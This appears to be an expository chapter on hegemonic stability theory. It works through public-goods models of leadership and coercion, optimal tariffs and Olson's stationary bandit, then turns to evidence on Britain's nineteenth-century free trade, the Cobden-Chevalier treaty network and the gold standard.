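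The agreement in the table is fairly stable because it would collapse if any of its three members left. Each member pays 5 and nets 8.5, while the state outside pays nothing and nets 13.5. If one member left, the remaining two would net 6.5 each by continuing together, but 6.8 each if they gave up the agreement and all four states split the cost of the smaller supply evenly. They would therefore give it up, and the state that left would also net 6.8, less than the 8.5 it had as a member. A small state under a hegemon lacks this reason to contribute, since the hegemon will pay whether or not it does.

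The states still have to settle which three will pay, and each would rather benefit without paying. Repeated dealings and institutions may help them agree. The results of Buchholz and colleagues also suggest that states of similar size agree more easily, and a hegemon's decline makes states more similar in size.

Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline may lead to an outcome that is better for the states as a group, and more fairly distributed, than the one at the height of its power. Hegemony would then be only one special case of international cooperation. This does not mean that decline usually helps, because a model can disprove a claim about all hegemonies without showing how often the claim is false.

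Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline but thought that Snidal's defence of the idea was ill-founded, so they offered their own model as a sounder basis for it. In their model, small states may gain from the decline, and Hovi and Rasch were surprised to find that the hegemon may gain too. In the pirate example, the hegemon could gain because, although it loses part of the benefit, it no longer has to bear the whole burden.

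Some scholars think this is roughly what happened after the war. Hausken and Plümper divide the period into 1945–1950, 1951–1970 and 1971–1995, and use a game to show when a hegemon benefits from becoming one of several joint leaders and when a follower benefits from contributing instead of free riding. More than one combination of leaders can be stable in their game, and the states prefer different ones. In *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, Bailin (2001) argues that a group of great powers took over the American role in the mid-1970s because institutions such as the International Monetary Fund were too large and inflexible to deal with a world crisis. The first summits of what became the Group of Seven took place around that time.

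That would make the Group of Seven a real k-group, but the case is hard to judge. Trade kept growing, as Snidal's argument allows. But the United States was still by far the largest member, and its decline had stopped by the 1980s, so it may have been large enough to provide much of the stability by itself.

### A leader who moves first may pay nothing

In the examples so far, nobody can commit to a contribution before the others choose theirs, but a leading state may be able to. Varian, in *Sequential Provision Of Public Goods*, found that a party that moves first may use the opportunity to contribute less. Compared with when the parties move together, the total supply may fall if the party that values the good most moves first, and is the same if the party that values it least moves first.

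In the Atlantis example, Big Atlantis is the leader and Little Atlantis is the follower. Their stakes are still 10 and 8. When they move at the same time, Big Atlantis supplies 10 and Little Atlantis supplies nothing, which gives them payoffs of 13.0 and 18.4 respectively.

When the leader moves first, it knows that the follower will bring the total up to 8 if it is any lower. If the leader supplies 3, for example, the follower adds 5. Any contribution below 8 therefore saves the follower money without producing more of the good. The leader's best options are to supply 10, for a payoff of 13.0, or to supply nothing and enjoy the follower's 8, for a payoff of 20.8, so it supplies nothing. The follower's payoff drops to 8.6, and the world has 8 units instead of 10.

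The leader will still pay if its stake is large enough. If the leader's stake is a and the follower's is f, paying alone gives the leader a·ln a − a, and holding back gives it a·ln f. Paying is better only if ln(a/f) is greater than 1, so a must be more than about 2.7 times f. If the follower's stake is 8, the leader's would need to be about 22.

The figure of 2.7 comes from the logarithm in this illustration, so it doesn't carry over to real countries. But the reasoning suggests that a narrow lead and a very large one have different effects. A state far ahead pays because the most that any other state would supply is too little for it. A state only somewhat ahead would also pay if it had to, but it can hold back and let the next state pay instead.

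Holding back works only if the follower believes the leader will not change its mind. Once the follower has supplied 8, another unit is worth 1.25 to the leader, so the leader would like to add two more. A follower that expects this will wait for the leader to provide the good. The leader therefore has to make its choice hard to reverse, for example by scrapping the ships it would need. A hegemon with a large navy already at sea will find it hard to convince anyone that it will not use those ships.

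Small states can also gain by moving first. Varian found that if the parties could bid for the right to move first, the one that valued the good least would win. In the illustration, moving first is worth 9.8 to the follower and 7.8 to the leader. An ally that has let its army run down for decades has in effect moved first, and its larger partner must decide how to respond.

In the late 1990s the political scientist Robert Pahre used formal models to challenge the assumption that hegemony helps collective action. "Leadership" in such models means something very different from what Kindleberger meant, since in Varian's game the player who moves first may use that position to avoid contributing. The game also assumes that the follower can afford to take over, which Britain could not in 1931.

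Laboratory experiments give Varian partial support. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had 192 students play in pairs for money. Each player divided 17 tokens between a private account and a shared one that paid both players. In one version, the shared account was worth about one and a half times as much to the high-stake player as to the other. Pairs put an average of 14.3 tokens into the shared account when both players chose at the same time, and 10.2 when the high-stake player moved first. Having the high-stake player move first therefore reduced contributions, but by much less than the theory predicts for selfish players, who would have put in 15 tokens when choosing at the same time and 6 when the high-stake player moved first.

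Few leaders got the follower to pay the whole cost. When a leader gave little or nothing, some followers gave less than was in their own interest, which cost both players money. Followers did this much more often when the low-stake player moved first than when the high-stake player did, so a large state that gives little might be punished less often than a small one.

In another version, the high-stake player's return was about 1.7 times the other's. At that ratio a selfish high-stake player should pay even when it moves first, so the threshold can fall well below 2.7 when the payoffs take a different form. The results fit the theory very well, with leaders paying and followers letting them. Gächter and colleagues conclude that followers were willing to punish a leader who gave nothing but unwilling to reward one who contributed. A hegemon that pays generously may therefore not persuade anyone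 else to pay.

The students in these games could not choose who went first. When Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) let players choose when to contribute, those with a high stake avoided committing early to a low contribution, and players tended to delay instead. States can usually delay too, so a hegemon may have fewer chances to shift the burden than Varian's game suggests. But if everyone waits, a good that is needed quickly, such as a loan in a panic, may come too late.

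## What separates a benevolent hegemon from a coercive one?

Snidal distinguished two strands of the theory, which differ on whether a hegemon can force other states to share the cost of a public good when it cannot persuade them. Scholars usually associate the benevolent strand with Kindleberger. In the coercive strand, which comes from Gilpin, the hegemon acts as a quasi-government. It could supply the goods alone, but it makes weaker states contribute and arranges the benefits in its own favour.

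A benevolent hegemon needs absolute size, because its own benefit has to cover the cost, while a coercive hegemon needs relative size, because it has to be strong enough to make other states pay. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, also traces this point to Snidal. If the other states grow while the hegemon stays the same, it may be as willing to patrol a sea lane as before but less able to make them pay for it.

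Snidal also asked why a state with the power to tax others would spend the money only on public goods when it could take things for itself too. Gilpin argued that supplying public goods makes the hegemon's power acceptable to weaker states. If acceptance is the aim, collecting more than the goods are worth would defeat the purpose. But Lanoszka points out that states may pay because they fear punishment or because they gain on balance, and neither reason implies that they think the hegemon has a right to collect. A hegemon that can do without their approval has no obvious reason to stop at a fair tax, so exploitation is a third possibility.

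### Supplying and extracting

In the pirate example, clearing the sea lane costs 30, and a clear lane is worth 40 to the hegemon and 60 to the other states combined. The table shows how much each side gains, compared with having pirates and paying nothing, when the other states transfer different sums to the hegemon.

| Does the hegemon clear the lane? | Transfer to the hegemon | Hegemon's net gain | Other states' net gain |
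|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Yes | 18 | 28 | 42 |
| Yes | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Yes | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Yes | 75 | 85 | −15 |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 20 | 20 | −20 |

With no transfer, the hegemon is benevolent, though it still gains 10. A transfer of 18 is the others' proportional share, since they receive 60% of the benefit and 18 is 60% of the cost of 30. At 30 they pay the full cost. At 60 they are no better off than they were with the pirates, and above 60 they are worse off. A hegemon that wants 75 must therefore threaten something worse than pirates, such as seizing ships itself or closing its market.

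The hegemon may struggle to collect even 18 from unwilling states. It gains 10 by patrolling unpaid, so nobody will believe a threat to stop patrolling. To collect, it needs an agreement, a way to exclude ships that do not pay, or a threat about something else.

If the hegemon compels the others to pay up to 30, it is coercive in Gilpin's sense, because it is making them share the cost of the patrols. Between 30 and 60, the label is less obvious, because the hegemon takes more than the patrols cost but the others are better off than they were with pirates. This is still exploitation if the hegemon uses its power to get the money.

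A hegemon can supply a lot or a little, and separately extract a lot or a little. The one that takes 75 clears the same lane as the one that takes nothing, so the patrols are no evidence of how it treats other states. A hegemon that demands little may also supply little. In Kindleberger's account, the United States of the early 1930s comes close to the row with no patrol and no transfer. A state that collects tribute and provides nothing in return belongs in the last row.

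In their game-theoretic model, Hausken and Plümper find that a hegemon pays for a public good alone if coercing others would cost it more than they would contribute. If it had to spend 20 on threats and enforcement to collect 18, for example, it would do better to let them free-ride. Such a hegemon looks benevolent, but it pays alone because that is cheaper. It becomes more likely to coerce others as the public good becomes more expensive.

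Hausken and Plümper suggest that the United States may have pressured Japan in the 1980s, when the rich countries were managing exchange rates together. A draft plan would have had the United States and Japan each provide 25% of the intervention in currency markets and the European Community 50%, but the compromise was 30%, 30% and 40%. Japan cooperated more readily than their model predicts, and they think its economic imbalance with the United States may have exposed it to American pressure. This is weak evidence, because the model may also be wrong.

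### Why a large country may want a tariff

A hegemon can also extract income by restricting its own market. Suppose a large country buys 100 million bags of coffee a year at $100 each, then puts a $10 tariff on each bag. Its consumers cut back to 90 million bags. The growers cannot sell the other 10 million bags elsewhere at the old price, so their price falls to $98. Consumers pay $108, and the government keeps the $10 difference.

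The importing country now pays foreigners $2 less on each of 90 million bags, which saves it $180 million. It loses about $40 million because its consumers go without some coffee that was worth more to them than it cost. Overall it gains $140 million. The growers lose $190 million, so the world as a whole is $50 million poorer.

The optimal tariff depends on the elasticity of foreign supply, the percentage by which foreign sellers change the quantity they offer when the price changes by 1%. In the coffee example, a 2% fall in price goes with a 10% fall in quantity, so the elasticity is 5. If the country bought 1% more coffee, the price of every bag would rise by 0.2%, so an extra bag costs the country as a whole 20% more than its price. A 20% tariff makes importers take this extra cost into account, which they would not do individually. In general, the optimal tariff is 1 divided by the elasticity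 of foreign supply. A small country can buy more without moving the world price, so the elasticity it faces is effectively infinite and its optimal tariff is zero.

Uribe (2026), in *Lecture On The Optimal Tariff*, derives a related rule for two whole trading economies. The government raises the tariff until the gain from cheaper imports no longer exceeds the harm from distorted prices at home. Imports and exports both fall. With one plausible set of numbers, the optimal tariff is 34%, far above the usual level of past American tariffs.

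A country's size is only a rough guide to this kind of power. In Uribe's model, a country with almost none of the world's population would still choose a tariff of nearly 40%, because nobody else makes its product and buyers cannot easily replace it. The rule that a small country's best tariff is zero holds only when its exports have close substitutes.

### Conybeare's objection and Gowa's reply

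In 1984 the political scientist John Conybeare argued against hegemonic stability theory that, if market power makes protection profitable, the hegemon may have more to gain than anyone else from exploiting weaker nations. Joanne Gowa replied that a hegemon that cares about its long-run reputation may hold back from exploiting them. Stone, Slantchev and London summarise the exchange in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008).

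The threat of retaliation alone would not keep a hegemon from imposing tariffs. When two countries with similar market power answer each other's tariffs, both usually end up worse off than under free trade, so each has a reason not to start. But Gowa (1989) notes in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that this reasoning assumes similar market power. The economist Harry Johnson had shown in the 1950s that a country with much more market power than its partner can come out ahead even after a full round of retaliation.

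Gowa's reply draws on the economics of monopoly. An established firm sometimes keeps its price below the most profitable level to discourage competitors from entering the market, a practice called limit pricing. A hegemon might likewise keep its tariffs low to discourage other countries from banding together. A dozen small countries in a customs union have market power that none has alone and can set an optimal tariff of their own. Gowa concedes that limit pricing may fail, because a potential competitor can guess why the price is low.

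Postwar American policy fits this argument poorly, because the United States encouraged the customs union that became the European Economic Community. Gowa suggests that the United States considered the union inevitable and supported it to influence its terms. For example, the Community agreed to treat foreign investors like its own, so American firms could avoid its tariffs by building factories in member countries.

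Reputation can also tempt a state to cheat. Gowa cites the economist Lester Telser, who argued that a seller can always turn its customers' goodwill into cash by cheating them. Only the loss of future gains deters the seller. In the pirate example, a hegemon that collects a proportional share nets 28 a year. If it suddenly demanded 60, it would net 70 that year. If the others then refused to pay anything ever again, it would net 10 a year, so it would gain 42 at once and lose 18 in every later year. The hegemon would profit from the demand only if it expected to lead for no more than two years afterward, or if it cared much less about later years.

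Britain may not have been strongly tempted to impose a tariff. Gowa reports two estimates of what it gave up in the nineteenth century by choosing free trade over the optimal tariff. Donald McCloskey put the loss at no more than 4% of national income. Douglas Irwin put it at about 0.5% in the very short run and much less later, and found that Britain gained overall if its example led other countries to cut their tariffs. A hegemon would not need much foresight, or much interest in goals other than income, to give up half a percent of its income. Gowa also notes that Conybeare's argument applies only to a hegemon that wants nothing but income. One that wants allies may open its market to them for political reasons.

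### The bandit who settles down

Mancur Olson returned to public goods in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), this time considering a ruler who takes as much as he can. He describes the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who in the 1920s taxed the people in his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most of his subjects seem to have much preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

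A roving bandit takes everything he finds, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking only part of what people produce each year. His subjects keep the rest, so they work and save, and he has more to tax. He also gains from protecting them and supplying other public goods that raise their income. Olson says the stationary bandit has an "encompassing interest" in the territory.

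The strength of this interest depends on how much of any extra income the ruler captures. If he captures a third, a dollar spent on roads pays for itself only if it raises his subjects' total income by at least three dollars. In general, a ruler who captures a share s of the gains will pay for any good that returns at least 1/s times its cost, so a ruler who captures a tenth needs a return of at least ten times the cost.

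Olson's earlier idea of a privileged group follows the same rule. A hegemon that receives 40% of the benefit will pay for anything whose total benefit is at least 2.5 times its cost, and for clearing the sea lane the ratio is about 3.3.

A second sea lane also costs 30 to clear but is worth only 60 to the world. The hegemon's own benefit is 24, less than the cost, so it leaves the pirates alone. If it could collect a third of the other states' benefit of 36, it would gain another 12, for a total of 36, and would clear the lane. The others would keep 24 instead of getting nothing. So a hegemon that can extract more may also supply more, and the states that pay may be better off than if they had ridden free on a hegemon that did less.

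High charges eventually defeat their purpose because they discourage the activity that produces the income. Olson's ruler raises taxes until a further increase would shrink his subjects' income enough to reduce his revenue. His subjects are better off than under anarchy, but he leaves them as little as he profitably can. Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state" because he thought such a ruler was more like a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, than a wolf. His objection is also relevant to the label "predatory hegemon", which the political scientist Stephen Walt has applied to the United States, because a state can provide a great deal and still take all it can.

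*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) compares this ruler with a democratic majority that can also tax everyone for its own benefit. The paper proves that the majority takes less, because its members earn market incomes and lose some of that income when taxes discourage production. If the majority earns a large enough share of all market income, it takes nothing from the minority. By the same reasoning, a hegemon whose own merchants send many ships through a strait loses more from a high toll than a state whose only income from the strait is tolls on others.

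The comparison with states fails in several ways. A stationary bandit has a monopoly of force, while a hegemon faces states that have their own armies and can often turn to another power for trade or protection. The bandit can tax almost everything his subjects earn, but a hegemon can reach foreign income mainly where it passes through the hegemon's market, currency or waters. It therefore captures only a small share of most foreign growth and has little reason to promote it. A hegemon may also collect at foreigners' expense without sharing the harm. In the coffee example, the growers lose more than the importing country gains, but their loss does not reduce the importing country's income.

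The most serious difference between a hegemon and a warlord concerns security. A warlord wants his peasants to be rich because he can then tax them more, but a hegemon that worries about relative gains, as states do in Krasner's version of the theory, may prefer a smaller world economy in which its lead is safer.

Olson's point about time applies better to hegemons. A ruler who expects to lose power soon will seize any asset that is worth more than the taxes he could collect from it before he goes. A hegemon has two time horizons, because its president or prime minister may leave office decades before the country loses its lead. A leader who plans only as far as the next election may therefore take what a country planning for the next generation would leave alone.

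### Coercion and domination

Lanoszka argues that hegemons should not be classified by how much coercion they use. When one state is far stronger than another, an observer can seldom tell whether the weaker one agreed freely or saw no alternative. Nor has anyone worked out how many threats it takes to make a benevolent hegemon coercive.

Coercion can also coexist with consent. Every democracy collects taxes under threat of punishment, and many citizens pay willingly as long as they see that cheats are punished. States may likewise contribute willingly to a common good if they see that others can't cheat with impunity. They may even approve when the hegemon punishes one of them, if the punishment protects an order that benefits the rest.

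Lanoszka proposes looking for domination instead, an idea he takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference but is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. One state dominates another if it watches the other's choices and can overrule them without regard to the other's interests. If the weaker state permits the interference and can stop it, the stronger state may be coercing it but does not dominate it.

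In 428 BC the city of Mytilene revolted against Athens. The Athenians put down the revolt, decided on a massacre and then changed their minds. Lanoszka still considers the relationship one of domination, since the city's survival depended on Athenian goodwill. He sees the Soviet Union's relations with its Eastern European satellites the same way. Their leaders made some decisions themselves, but they relied on Moscow for their political survival and risked invasion if they went too far. He contrasts this with the United States' role in Western Europe in the early Cold War, which the historian Geir Lundestad called an "empire by invitation". The Americans also used pressure there, but largely in ways the Europeans wanted.

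The clearest test is what happens when a state tries to leave. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and Stone and colleagues observe that its security hardly suffered, because the United States could not in practice stop protecting it. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet army overthrew its government.

Lanoszka admits that domination is hard to measure. It depends on what the stronger state would do if the weaker one made a different choice, and the weaker one often never does. Domination is also separate from how much a hegemon takes. The coffee growers may be free to sell elsewhere and still lose $190 million, while a satellite may receive generous aid from a state that would invade it if it changed sides. So domination has to be judged in addition to supply and extraction.

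### How to tell in practice

A hegemon may also treat its partners differently. The United States that Western Europeans invited in showed much less restraint in Latin America and Southeast Asia, so it is safer to classify a relationship than a whole hegemony. Most of the useful evidence is about money, penalties and what happens in bad years:

- **Conduct in a crisis.** Keeping a market open costs little during a boom. A hegemon that keeps buying and lending in a slump, against the wishes of its own farmers and bankers, is supplying something.
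- **Payments compared with costs.** If the others pay less than the good costs, they are at most helping to fund it. If they pay more, the hegemon is making a profit, and it matters whether it used its power to get it.
- **What the charge depends on.** A charge that rises with the benefit a state receives looks like a share of the cost. One that rises with how badly a state needs the hegemon looks like a rent, above all if the hegemon sets it case by case and changes it at will.
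- **The penalty for refusing.** A state that does not pay may simply lose the good. If the hegemon punishes it in unrelated ways, the hegemon may be able to collect more than the good is worth. How much more depends on the state's outside options, which formal models of economic threats try to measure.
- **The freedom to leave.** The fate of states that have left, or tried to, is better evidence than a clause in a treaty. If none has tried, the reason may be satisfaction or fear.
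- **Expensive substitutes.** When states pay for their own navies, payment systems or trade blocs although the hegemon's are cheaper, they probably expect it to charge more or shut them out later. They may be mistaken, so this is evidence about the hegemon's reputation and only indirectly about its conduct.

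## Did British power open the world economy in the nineteenth century?

Pax Britannica is the older of the theory's two cases, and Britain was strong enough to count as a hegemon. Around 1840 it made 29% of the world's manufactured goods and 37% of the world's textiles, according to figures that Irwin and Chepeliev cite in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (2020). It is less clear how this strength affected other countries' policies. *Before Hegemony* (Lacher and Germann 2012) reports that critics have long faulted the theory for failing to show how Britain's economic weight shaped relations between states. European trade became freer and most major currencies moved to the gold standard, but other governments had their own reasons for both changes.

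### From the Corn Laws to the treaty network

The Corn Laws taxed imported grain to keep prices high for British farmers. From 1828 the duty rose when British grain was cheap and fell when it was expensive. Robert Peel, the Conservative prime minister, got Parliament to repeal the laws in 1846, which split his party. In 1849 Parliament also repealed the Navigation Acts, which had reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships. Britain did not make either repeal conditional on what other countries did.

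In the Cobden-Chevalier treaty of January 1860, named after its British and French negotiators, France cut its duties on goods such as steam engines and leather, and in return Britain cut its duties on wine and French fashion goods. The motives were partly political. France had alarmed the British by supporting Italian unification, and William Gladstone, Britain's finance minister, saw the treaty as an alternative to war, according to the Times Higher Education book review *Britain hoists the flag for free trade*.

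The treaty contained a most-favoured-nation clause, under which each country promised the other any lower duty it later gave to a third country. Suppose France charges 30% on iron in general but 20% on British iron. If it then signs a treaty with Belgium that lowers the duty on Belgian iron to 15%, the duty on British iron also falls to 15%. Sweden still faces the 30% duty, so it has a reason to seek a treaty too. European countries signed more than fifty such treaties in about fifteen years, by a count that Timini cites in *Revisiting the 'Cobden-Chevalier network' trade and welfare effects* (2021).

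The lower duties were an excludable good, because only countries with a treaty got them. Britain also had fewer treaty partners than some other powers. Accominotti and Flandreau (2006), in *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?*, list the treaties among fourteen trading powers with their dates. By the end of 1866, Belgium had treaties with ten of the others, France with nine and Britain with five. Britain had already given away most of the concessions it could have offered in a bargain.

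Cheap American and Russian wheat reached Europe in the 1870s, and Germany raised its tariffs in 1879. In a 1977 comparison of how countries responded to the slump of 1873 to 1896, Gourevitch puts Germany and France among those that protected both industry and farming, while Britain protected neither.

The turn to protection was milder than often claimed. Stein (1984), in *The hegemon's dilemma*, points out that the new farm duties fell mostly on countries outside the treaty network, chiefly the United States. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted revenue that did not depend on the individual German states, and the duties he introduced were moderate. France later signed some treaties with rates below its own legislature's minimum. Stein argues that such a trade regime can survive the hegemon's decline and that only a complete political break, such as a war, can destroy it.

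### How little Britain pressed other states

McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, looked for evidence that Britain used threats and inducements to open Europe's markets, and found British behaviour generally inconsistent with the theory. In a standard history of British commercial diplomacy, he found only one clear case in which Britain tied tariffs to another issue. In 1836 it warned Portugal, which relied on British protection, that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised them anyway.

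Patrick O'Brien and Geoffrey Pigman similarly argued, in a 1992 article on free trade and British hegemony, that Britain adopted free trade for its own reasons and did little to make other sovereign states follow. Colonies and states on which Britain forced treaties, such as China, had much less choice.

McKeown's own explanation is a political business cycle, in which governments raise tariffs in bad years and lower them in good ones. This fits the timing of the 1870s. Stein objects that the cycle can explain why markets closed while Britain was still dominant, but not why a hegemon pursues openness in good years.

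Stein argues that even a hegemon needs followers and must make concessions to get them. On his account, the liberal trade of the 1860s rested on unequal bargains in which Britain accepted discrimination against its own goods. These bargains made trade freer among some countries but left much protection in place. He therefore denies that the treaties provided a collective good, although he accepts that the growth they stimulated may have benefited countries that had not signed.

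Britain, though the strongest economy, accepted such terms because it had opened its market to everyone, including countries that taxed British goods heavily. It could not threaten to deny access without abandoning free trade, and it kept free trade even after 1879, when it could have answered the new tariffs with its own.

For Europe, this is strong evidence against the coercive version of the theory. The benevolent version does not require threats, since Britain could have opened other markets by example or through the treaties.

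### Whether Britain led by example

In 1991 the economist John Nye questioned whether Britain traded more freely than France, with which it signed the treaty of 1860. He measured protection by dividing customs revenue by the value of imports. By this measure, protection in the 1830s was 50.15% in Britain and 21.45% in France, and France remained less protected than Britain for the first three quarters of the century.

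Douglas Irwin replied that France banned many imports outright. A ban keeps goods out but raises no revenue, so a measure based on tariff revenue makes a country with many bans look open. He preferred to measure imports as a share of national income, which was 13.1% in Britain and 5.1% in France during the 1830s. This reverses the ranking and makes Britain the more open country.

Accominotti and Flandreau compared measured protection with the ratio of imports to income in ten countries between 1850 and 1870. Where measured protection was 1% higher, the ratio was about 0.7% lower, so the two measures generally agree. They agree much more closely within a single country over time than across countries. The figures therefore show fairly well when Britain or France changed its trade policy, but they are a poor guide to which was more open in a given year.

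Measured protection was already falling in many countries during the 1840s and 1850s, and it was lower in the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland than in Britain. France lifted bans on clocks, leather, cotton thread and other goods between 1834 and 1836, a decade before Britain repealed the Corn Laws, and removed 200 items from its list of dutiable goods in 1855. Accominotti and Flandreau conclude that Britain was a typical member of a general movement toward freer trade. They concede, half seriously, that Britain's example might have worked extremely well after 1846, but it cannot explain the French measures of the 1830s.

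Britain also kept some high duties. Econlib's *The Myth of Free-Trade Britain*, an essay setting out Nye's argument, says Britain freed trade mostly in goods where it had little to fear from competitors. The few goods it still taxed heavily had once made up a large part of its trade. Some of these duties only raised revenue, because nobody in Britain grew the taxed products. The heavy duty on wine is harder to defend on those grounds, because wine was a major French export and competed with British beer.

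### Did the treaties raise trade?

The historian Paul Bairoch estimates that the volume of European exports grew by 3.7% a year in the 1840s, 5.4% in the 1850s and 4.9% in the 1860s. Exports grew fastest in the 1850s, before most of the treaties existed.

Growth might have been even slower without the treaties, so Accominotti and Flandreau compared country pairs that had a treaty to pairs that did not. They used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Their data covered about thirty countries at five dates from 1850 to 1870, for a total of 1,342 observations. When they allowed for lasting differences between pairs, their estimates ranged from 8% less trade under a treaty to 22% more. None of these estimates differed reliably from zero, and Accominotti and Flandreau concluded that the treaties "did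 not contribute to expand trade at all".

That claim is stronger than their results support. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase of 30%, about what Timini later found.

Timini's main change was to include what each country's producers sold at home. A country with treaties covering most of its foreign trade may sell more to nearly all its partners, so comparing those partners with one another will not reveal the increase. Comparing foreign sales with home sales will, because producers have switched from domestic to foreign customers. Using data from 1855 to 1875, Timini found that the treaties raised trade between members by almost 30% on average, though the effect varied a good deal between treaties. He also reports that Markus Lampe, who studied trade by sector, had found gains for some goods but none for trade as a whole.

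The effect on total trade was smaller. In *The relevance of trade policy* (2021), Timini estimates it at almost 10%, with a welfare gain of 0.3%. Small open economies gained most in welfare, and non-members lost very little trade. European exports were growing by about 5% a year, so a 10% gain is roughly two years' growth.

Timini's method is probably better, because it captures an effect that the earlier comparison could miss. He finds that the treaty network helped trade, but countries other than Britain signed most of the treaties in it, so his result does not show that Britain played the central role.

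### Was free trade a sacrifice?

Britain might still have lost income, to the benefit of other countries, by opening its own market. McCloskey argued in 1980 that it did, because cutting tariffs lowered the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, known as its terms of trade. When a large country cuts its tariff on wheat, it buys more from abroad and drives up the price it pays foreign sellers. It must also sell more cloth to pay for the wheat, which drives down the price of cloth. Britain sold so much of the world's cloth that these price changes could outweigh the usual gains from trade.

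Irwin and Chepeliev tested this with a model of the British economy in 1841 that has eighteen sectors and three sources of income (land, labour and capital). They treated the Corn Laws as equivalent to a 28% tariff on grain, removed it, and let prices and output adjust. They assumed that a 1% rise in British export prices would reduce foreign demand by 5%, and that a 1% rise in the price of raw cotton would increase its supply by only 1%.

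In the model, grain imports rise by 58 to 76%. Foreign growers' prices rise by 6 to 9%, so Britain does not get the whole benefit of removing the duty. British grain output falls by 10 to 12%, close to the actual 13% fall in wheat production between 1845 and 1849. Landowners lose 3 to 4% of their income, while wages and the return on capital rise by about 1%. The richest tenth of the population is 1.4% worse off, and everyone else gains between 0.3 and 0.6%, partly because poorer families spent a large share of their income on food.

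For the country as a whole, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. The table compares this result with other estimates, most of them for the wider move to free trade.

| Source | Change in policy | Effect on Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Harley and McCloskey, 1981 | Tariff cut of 21 percentage points, 1841–1881 | Loss of at most 6% of national income |
| Irwin, 1988 | Wider move to free trade | Loss of 1.6 to 2.0% of national income |
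| Irwin and Chepeliev | Corn Law repeal alone | Little change, perhaps a loss of 0.1% |
| Irwin and Chepeliev | Average tariff falls by about two thirds | Loss of 0.1 to 0.6% |

Irwin and Chepeliev report the first two estimates. The half a percent that Gowa took from Irwin's 1988 article presumably refers to a different case. The size of Britain's loss depends heavily on how strongly foreign buyers respond to British prices, with a weaker response meaning a larger loss. Irwin and Chepeliev say that the 1988 estimate used poorly estimated figures for that response. If Britain had been too small to affect world prices, their model would show a gain of 0.5 to 1.1% from the wider tariff cuts.

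Nye also disputes that Britain made a sacrifice. Dakhlia and Nye (2004), in *Tax Britannica*, simulated removing all the tariffs Britain kept after repeal and found a substantial gain. If so, Britain had stopped short of the policy that suited it best. Irwin and Chepeliev reply that this model considers consumption but leaves out Britain's power over export prices, which is the reason to expect a loss from removing tariffs.

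Foreigners gained what Britain lost through worse prices. Grain exporters in Prussia, Poland and Denmark received more for their wheat, foreign customers paid less for cloth, and American cotton planters, who relied on slave labour, could charge more for their cotton. This transfer from Britain to the rest of the world was small. The clearest losers were British landowners, who lost a share of their income several times larger than the country as a whole did.

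Peel does not seem to have repealed the Corn Laws to benefit other countries. Irwin (1989), in *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws*, finds that economic ideas had a crucial influence on him, although he remained sceptical of political economy as a doctrine. According to the Times Higher Education review, Peel was responding to famine and wanted to stop interest groups from lobbying over the grain duties. Cobden had wider aims, since he believed free trade could abolish war. A government can pursue free trade for any of these reasons without seeing itself as responsible for the world economy.

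### How London lent and how the Bank of England moved gold

Britain's role in money was larger. When a merchant in Hamburg bought coffee from Brazil, he often paid in sterling, even though no British firm had bought or sold the coffee. The exporter received a bill, a promise by a London bank to pay a fixed sum in, say, three months. If he did not want to wait, he could sell the bill at once for slightly less than that sum. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* gives one estimate that sterling bills settled 60% of world trade before 1914.

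Foreign firms kept money in London to meet these bills, and foreign governments and central banks kept part of their reserves there because deposits, unlike gold, earned interest. Britain in turn had perhaps £350 million in short-term loans and deposits abroad. All of this money could move quickly if interest rates changed.

The Bank of England controlled the most important of these rates, Bank Rate, at which it discounted bills. London's commercial banks tied their own deposit and lending rates to it. When gold was leaving London, the Bank could raise Bank Rate, for example from 3% to 5%. Foreigners then left their money in London for longer, and British investors brought theirs home to earn the higher return. Fewer foreigners borrowed by issuing bills, and those who had planned to sell bonds in London often waited. Because these responses drew gold to London or kept it there, the Bank could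 manage with a gold reserve of only about £30 million.

John Maynard Keynes wrote that the Bank of England "could almost have claimed to be the conductor of ...". Other central banks usually raised their rates when the Bank did, but London still attracted gold.

The other European central banks protected themselves with higher interest rates, which attracted money from outside Europe or reduced Europe's usual lending there. Latin American and other poorer countries had thin financial markets and often no central bank, so they could do little about it. They were usually the ones in danger of having to stop exchanging their currencies for gold. Europe therefore enjoyed the stability of the gold standard partly at the expense of poorer countries.

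Kindleberger wanted a stabiliser to lend abroad, but a rise in Bank Rate did nearly the reverse, holding back foreign loans to protect Britain's own reserve.

### Did Britain manage the gold standard?

Eichengreen examines separately how the system began, how it ran in normal years and how it got through crises.

Britain officially adopted the gold standard in 1821 and remained almost alone on it for half a century. Most other major countries used silver, or silver and gold together. After 1870 new silver mines in Nevada and elsewhere drove down the price of silver, which fell by 15% in London between 1871 and 1881. Any country that still turned silver freely into coins risked inflation. Germany moved to gold in 1871, and nearly all the countries that had used both metals followed.

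Britain influenced other governments' decisions to adopt the gold standard but did not decide for them. A country on gold had a stable exchange rate with sterling, which made it easier to borrow in London, and several governments hoped to win some of London's financial business. But each adapted the standard to its own needs. France, for example, charged a premium on gold when it wanted to keep its gold, and the central banks of France, Belgium and Switzerland could still redeem their notes in silver.

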